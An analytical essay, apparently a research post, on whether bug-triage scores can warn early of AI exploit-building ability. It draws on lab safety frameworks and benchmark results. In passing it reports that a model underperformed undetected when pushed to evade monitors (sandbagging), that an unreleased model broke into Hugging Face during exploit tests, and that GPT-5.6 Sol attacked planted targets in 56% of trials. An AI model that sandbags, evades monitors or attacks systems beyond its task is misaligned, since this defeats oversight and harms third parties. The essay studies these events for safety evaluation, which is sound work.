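A triage score gives early warning only if it rises before exploit construction success does, and soon enough for a developer to prepare. It also has to stay low for some models, because a warning triggered by every model gives no information. And it should be hard to lower by accident, or a model tested with poor tools could appear harmless. How much time a developer needs depends on its capability threshold and on what it has promised to do when a model reaches that threshold.

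### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds. A model is "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It is "Critical" if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a broad goal. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's developer doesn't yet know about.

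A model that reaches the High cyber threshold needs safeguards before release, but one that reaches Critical needs them during development. A warning that a model may reach Critical is therefore late if it comes after training.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change as a rewrite. But OpenAI applied the 2025 definitions when it classified Astra as Critical on September 1, and it doesn't seem to have published a replacement since.

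Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift here means help beyond what an attacker could get without generative AI, and the definition doesn't mention exploits.

Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to the threshold. It also sets a lower "alert threshold" so that a model can't cross the real one unnoticed between full assessments. If a model reaches the alert threshold but still seems far from the real one, the company may move the alert threshold. The framework doesn't specify which test results count towards the cyber alert. The April update also added a tier of "tracked" levels for less severe risks, but none for cyber.

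Gemini 3.1 Pro set off Google's cyber alert without reaching the threshold, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks AI companies' documents. In ExploitBench, the same model built engine primitives for 16 of 41 bugs but never escaped V8's sandbox. If that is typical, the alert goes off somewhere between the first primitives and complete exploits, which is reasonable. But outsiders can't tell how much of the safety margin is left. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticizes how much the company leaves to its own judgment.

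The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research, but none for cyber attacks. This may not be Anthropic's whole policy, because it deals with some legal requirements in separate documents, and it restricted access to Mythos Preview even without a listed cyber threshold. Anthropic also writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls cyber thresholds challenging to set and evaluate.

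None of these three frameworks lists triage, triggering or intermediate primitives as a cyber alert. The closest parallel is OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which has a "leading indicator" (a superhuman research agent) and a "lagging indicator" (a sustained speed-up in AI progress), but OpenAI gives no such pair for cyber.

The evidence OpenAI published for classifying Astra as Critical was also about exploits and included no triage score. Besides the ExploitBench results, OpenAI described assessments in which experts worked with the model on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both. It combined them into a full browser takeover that escaped the sandbox and an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

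A model could also reach either of OpenAI's levels without a memory exploit. For example, a model that could break into company networks through outdated software and reused passwords might qualify as High without analyzing any crashes, in which case triage scores would give no warning.

### Hits, false alarms and misses

The KEX-bench results are enough for a small trial of a triage alarm. Suppose an evaluator sounds the alarm for any configuration (an agent paired with a model) that crashes the kernel in at least 15 of the 25 Linux tasks without a PoC. Suppose a configuration counts as dangerous if it builds at least seven primitives, an arbitrary threshold. A hit is a dangerous configuration that sets off the alarm, and a miss is a dangerous one that doesn't. A false alarm is a configuration that sets it off but isn't dangerous.

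Four of the 11 configurations set off this alarm. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both running in Claude Code, are hits, with 14 and seven primitives. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex are false alarms, with five and three. There are no misses, so the alarm catches everything dangerous but is right only half the time. Moving the cutoff, or changing what counts as dangerous, gives different results:

| Alarm sounds at | Dangerous = at least 7 primitives | | | Dangerous = at least 1 primitive | | |
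|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Hits | False alarms | Misses |
| 1 crash | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 crashes | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 crashes | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 crashes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 16 crashes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 18 crashes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Sonnet crashed the kernel in exactly 15 tasks and the two OpenAI models in 17 each, so raising the cutoff from 15 to 16 misses Sonnet and still flags both OpenAI models falsely. No cutoff catches both dangerous configurations with fewer than two false alarms. If building a single primitive counts as dangerous, a cutoff of six classifies all 11 configurations correctly. Crash counts can therefore be used to identify which configurations build primitives at all, but not which are good at building them.

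Even these figures overstate the alarm's performance. Anyone who picks the cutoff after seeing the results can avoid misses, and with only two dangerous configurations, zero misses is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 84%. At cutoffs of seven or below, a miss is impossible by definition, because every successful primitive also counts as a crash. The crashes and primitives also come from the same runs, so a hit detects an ability the model already had rather than giving advance warning of it.

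A fairer test would use crashes from one set of runs to predict primitives in another. The same configurations also attempted every task with a PoC, which gives some idea of what slightly better models might do without one. Suppose a configuration is dangerous if it builds at least ten of the 25 Linux primitives when given a PoC. Four configurations meet that threshold: Opus 4.6 (23), Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code (19), GPT-5.4 (12) and Sonnet 4.6 in OpenCode (10).

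With the cutoff at 15 crashes, the alarm now has three hits, one false alarm and one miss. GPT-5.4 was a false alarm by the first measure but is a hit by this one, so its crashes did indicate an ability that its unaided primitives didn't fully show. The miss is Sonnet in OpenCode, which crashed the kernel in only 12 tasks.

A single run can also put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the Linux test with PoCs five times, and the model would have counted as dangerous in only four of those runs.

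### Ruling danger out

An evaluator could use a low triage score to rule out exploit ability and skip the expensive test. KEX-bench may support this, since the five configurations that crashed the kernel in five tasks or fewer built no primitives.

Yet four of those five built one or two Linux primitives when they had a PoC. Haiku 4.5 built two in OpenCode, where it had never crashed the kernel without help, but none in Claude Code, where it had crashed the kernel in three tasks. Two primitives out of 25 is still a poor result, so the low scores correctly ruled out strong ability, though not all ability. Even limited ability matters because a real attacker can often start from a published PoC.

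A larger risk is that the score understates what the model can do. Sonnet 4.6, for example, sets off the 15-crash alarm in Claude Code but not in OpenCode. In ExploitBench, an alarm at 20 triggered bugs would have gone off for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the uncoached test but not in the coached one, where many of its connections failed. In CyberBinGym, GPT-5.6 triggered a third as many bugs with its reasoning switched off. An evaluator who saw only the lower score in any of these cases would have had little reason to suspect it was too low.

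Safeguards also lower scores. OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to get around its cyber restrictions, and Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured what Astra could do using the less restricted access it gives approved defenders, so an outside evaluator with ordinary access might get a much lower score from the same model.

Refusals probably affect triage less than exploit construction, because diagnosing crashes is ordinary maintenance work. In Forescout's 2026 test, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex's refusals lowered only its exploit score.

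Deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) is harder to deal with. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. This mostly shows what Astra can do under instruction, and OpenAI doesn't report that it sandbags unprompted. If a model does sandbag, OpenAI lets evaluators either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's honest score. Under the second option, triage scores could no longer be used to rule out any strong model, because a cautious upper bound would almost always lie above the cutoff.

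Low triage scores are more useful for screening small or older models, because the leading models no longer score low on triage tests that measure triggering. An evaluator could run each small or older model in several agents and judge it by its best result, which would have corrected the error with Sonnet in OpenCode.

### When every new model sets off the alarm

The opposite use is to treat a high triage score as a sign that exploit ability is near. The strength of that evidence is the share of dangerous models that set off the alarm divided by the share of other models that do:

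P(alarm | dangerous) / P(alarm | not dangerous)

With a cutoff of 15 crashes and seven primitives counting as dangerous, both dangerous configurations set off the alarm, as do two of the nine others. Dangerous configurations are therefore 4.5 times as likely to set it off. The odds that a randomly chosen configuration is dangerous are 2 to 9, or 18%. An alarm multiplies those odds by 4.5, which raises the chance to 50%. With a cutoff of one crash, the ratio is only about 1.1, and an alarm raises the chance to just 20%. Once every configuration sets off the alarm, the ratio is 1 and the alarm adds no information.

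Something similar has already happened with security competition puzzles, an easier kind of test that developers once relied on. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI then began to plan as though each new model could reach the High threshold. This sensible precaution meant nobody needed to predict exactly when a model would reach it. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

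A warning that was always on didn't help predict when a model would reach the next threshold, though. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical less than seven months after that release, and 25 days after first saying that it couldn't rule this out. It based that first warning, in August, on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations of coding and cyber ability.

One fix is to raise the cutoff, which Google DeepMind allows for in its own alerts. A CyberGym cutoff of 80% would have correctly separated Mythos Preview from Opus 4.8, which was far worse at exploiting Firefox, but nobody could have known to choose that cutoff without first seeing the exploit results. The two models' CyberGym scores were also only five points apart, a smaller gap than the 12 points between Sonnet's crash rates in two different agents in KEX-bench.

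False alarms cost money as well. When OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring to everything the model did with tools. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running a monitored model. A developer that did this for every model with a good triage score would soon be monitoring nearly all its models this way, and might start to take the alarm less seriously.

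Models also reach the ceiling on tests of exploit construction, as Astra did on ExploitBench. On OpenAI's newer set of V8 bugs, models again differed in both success rate and tokens used. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, reports that Astra used about 75,000 tokens at its peak success rate, while GPT-5.6 Sol used nearly 140,000 and succeeded far less often.

Evaluators could refresh triage tests with new bugs. They could also grade how well models explain bugs instead of whether they trigger them, which might leave more room for scores to improve. Strong models might then get different scores again, but nobody has shown that scores on such a test would rise before exploit scores do.

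### Signals closer to an exploit

Evaluators have other candidates for a warning signal. They can look for the first primitives a model builds, follow its conversion rate from triggers to primitives, supply a PoC, or remove the defences. KEX-bench allows a rough comparison of the first two with triggering. Six configurations built at least one Linux primitive without a PoC. The table gives the rank correlation between each signal, measured in those Linux runs, and the number of primitives that the same six built when they had PoCs:

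| Signal, from Linux runs without a PoC | Linux primitives with a PoC | Windows primitives with a PoC |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a crash | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Primitives built | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Conversion rate, trigger to primitive | 0.94 | 0.70 |

On Linux, ranking the six configurations by the number of primitives they built without a PoC gives exactly the same order as ranking them by their success with one. Part of this match comes from using the same 25 tasks both times, because an agent that can solve a task without a PoC will usually solve it with one. On the Windows tasks, which use different bugs and tools, primitives predict success no better than crashes do. The advantage of primitives may therefore be smaller than the Linux results suggest, although six configurations are too few to settle the matter.

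ExploitBench gives stronger support for using primitives as the warning sign. In May, only one of the nine models, Mythos Preview, achieved code execution in the main test. An alarm set at 20 triggered bugs would have gone off for five models, and one set at the first engine primitive would have gone off for six. An alarm set at the first general primitive would have gone off only for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 did achieve code execution on one bug when it ran in Codex CLI. The general primitive was the most accurate of the three signals, but it left the least time to act because it was the closest to a working exploit.

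Partial successes also rose before full exploits did in the Firefox test. Opus 4.6 gained partial control far more often than it built a full exploit, and Mythos Preview's full exploits came two months later. Partial control gave no more warning than triggering scores did, but it is much stronger evidence that a model is starting to build exploits.

A conversion rate by itself is a poor early warning. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.3-Codex have almost the same rate in KEX-bench, although GPT-5.3-Codex crashed the kernel in nearly three times as many tasks. In ExploitBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro turned a larger share of its triggers into engine primitives than GPT-5.5 did, but only GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox. The rate is more useful for comparing successive models from one developer, because a rise would suggest that the step from crash to primitive is getting easier.

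Supplying a PoC can reveal an ability that a test without one would miss. Sonnet 4.6 built no Windows primitives without a PoC in either Claude Code or OpenCode, but with PoCs it built five of 20 in Claude Code and six of 20 in OpenCode. Success with a PoC is therefore an early warning that success without one may follow. This signal will probably weaken as models learn to trigger nearly every bug themselves.

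Tests with the defences removed can also give early warning. In ExploitGym, the four weakest models exploited a few bugs with mitigations off but none with them on, so results without defences start to rise while results with them are still at zero. Such tests also suit OpenAI's thresholds, which refer to hardened targets, because an evaluator could restore the defences in stages and see how far each model gets. No dated series shows how long models take to go from one stage to the next. If a single new model can make that jump, even these tests would leave little time.

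Like triage scores, all of these signals depend on good elicitation. They will also fall if a model refuses, gives up early or sandbags, and probably by more than triage scores, because building an exploit takes longer and looks more harmful.

### Whether triage belongs in the set

A frontier developer has good reason to stop using triage scores as an early warning. ExploitBench measures the dangerous ability directly, and one run for Mythos Preview cost about $25,000, a trivial amount compared with the cost of training such a model. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can find evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", and a triage test doesn't meet that standard if models with very different exploit rates get nearly the same score. Continuing to report triage scores could also do harm if someone skipped the exploit test because of a low score.

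Cost matters more when developers test often. OpenAI wants evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, with occasional deeper studies to validate them, and Google DeepMind may run lighter versions of its early warning tests on updated models. Automated triage tests would suit frequent testing because a developer could run them on every saved version of a model during training. An unexpected jump in the triage score would be a reason to run the full exploit test sooner, even if the score was hard to interpret.

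Exploit tests can also be dangerous to run. In the incident that prompted OpenAI's changes, an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says this happened while agents were running ExploitGym. OpenAI later built a simulation from ExploitGym's hardest tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. An agent diagnosing a crash could also misbehave, but it isn't instructed to break into anything.

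Triage is perhaps most useful as a check on the exploit test. A model that diagnoses and triggers most bugs but exploits almost none may be unable to go further, as Kimi K3 seemed to be in CyberBinGym. It may also be refusing, giving up or hiding what it can do. Opus 4.7's early exits in ExploitGym left it far behind GPT-5.5 on V8 bugs, although the two had triggered similar numbers of them in ExploitBench. Such a mismatch is a reason to read the records of the attempts before accepting the low score. Triage would still work as a check even if every frontier model got the maximum triage score.
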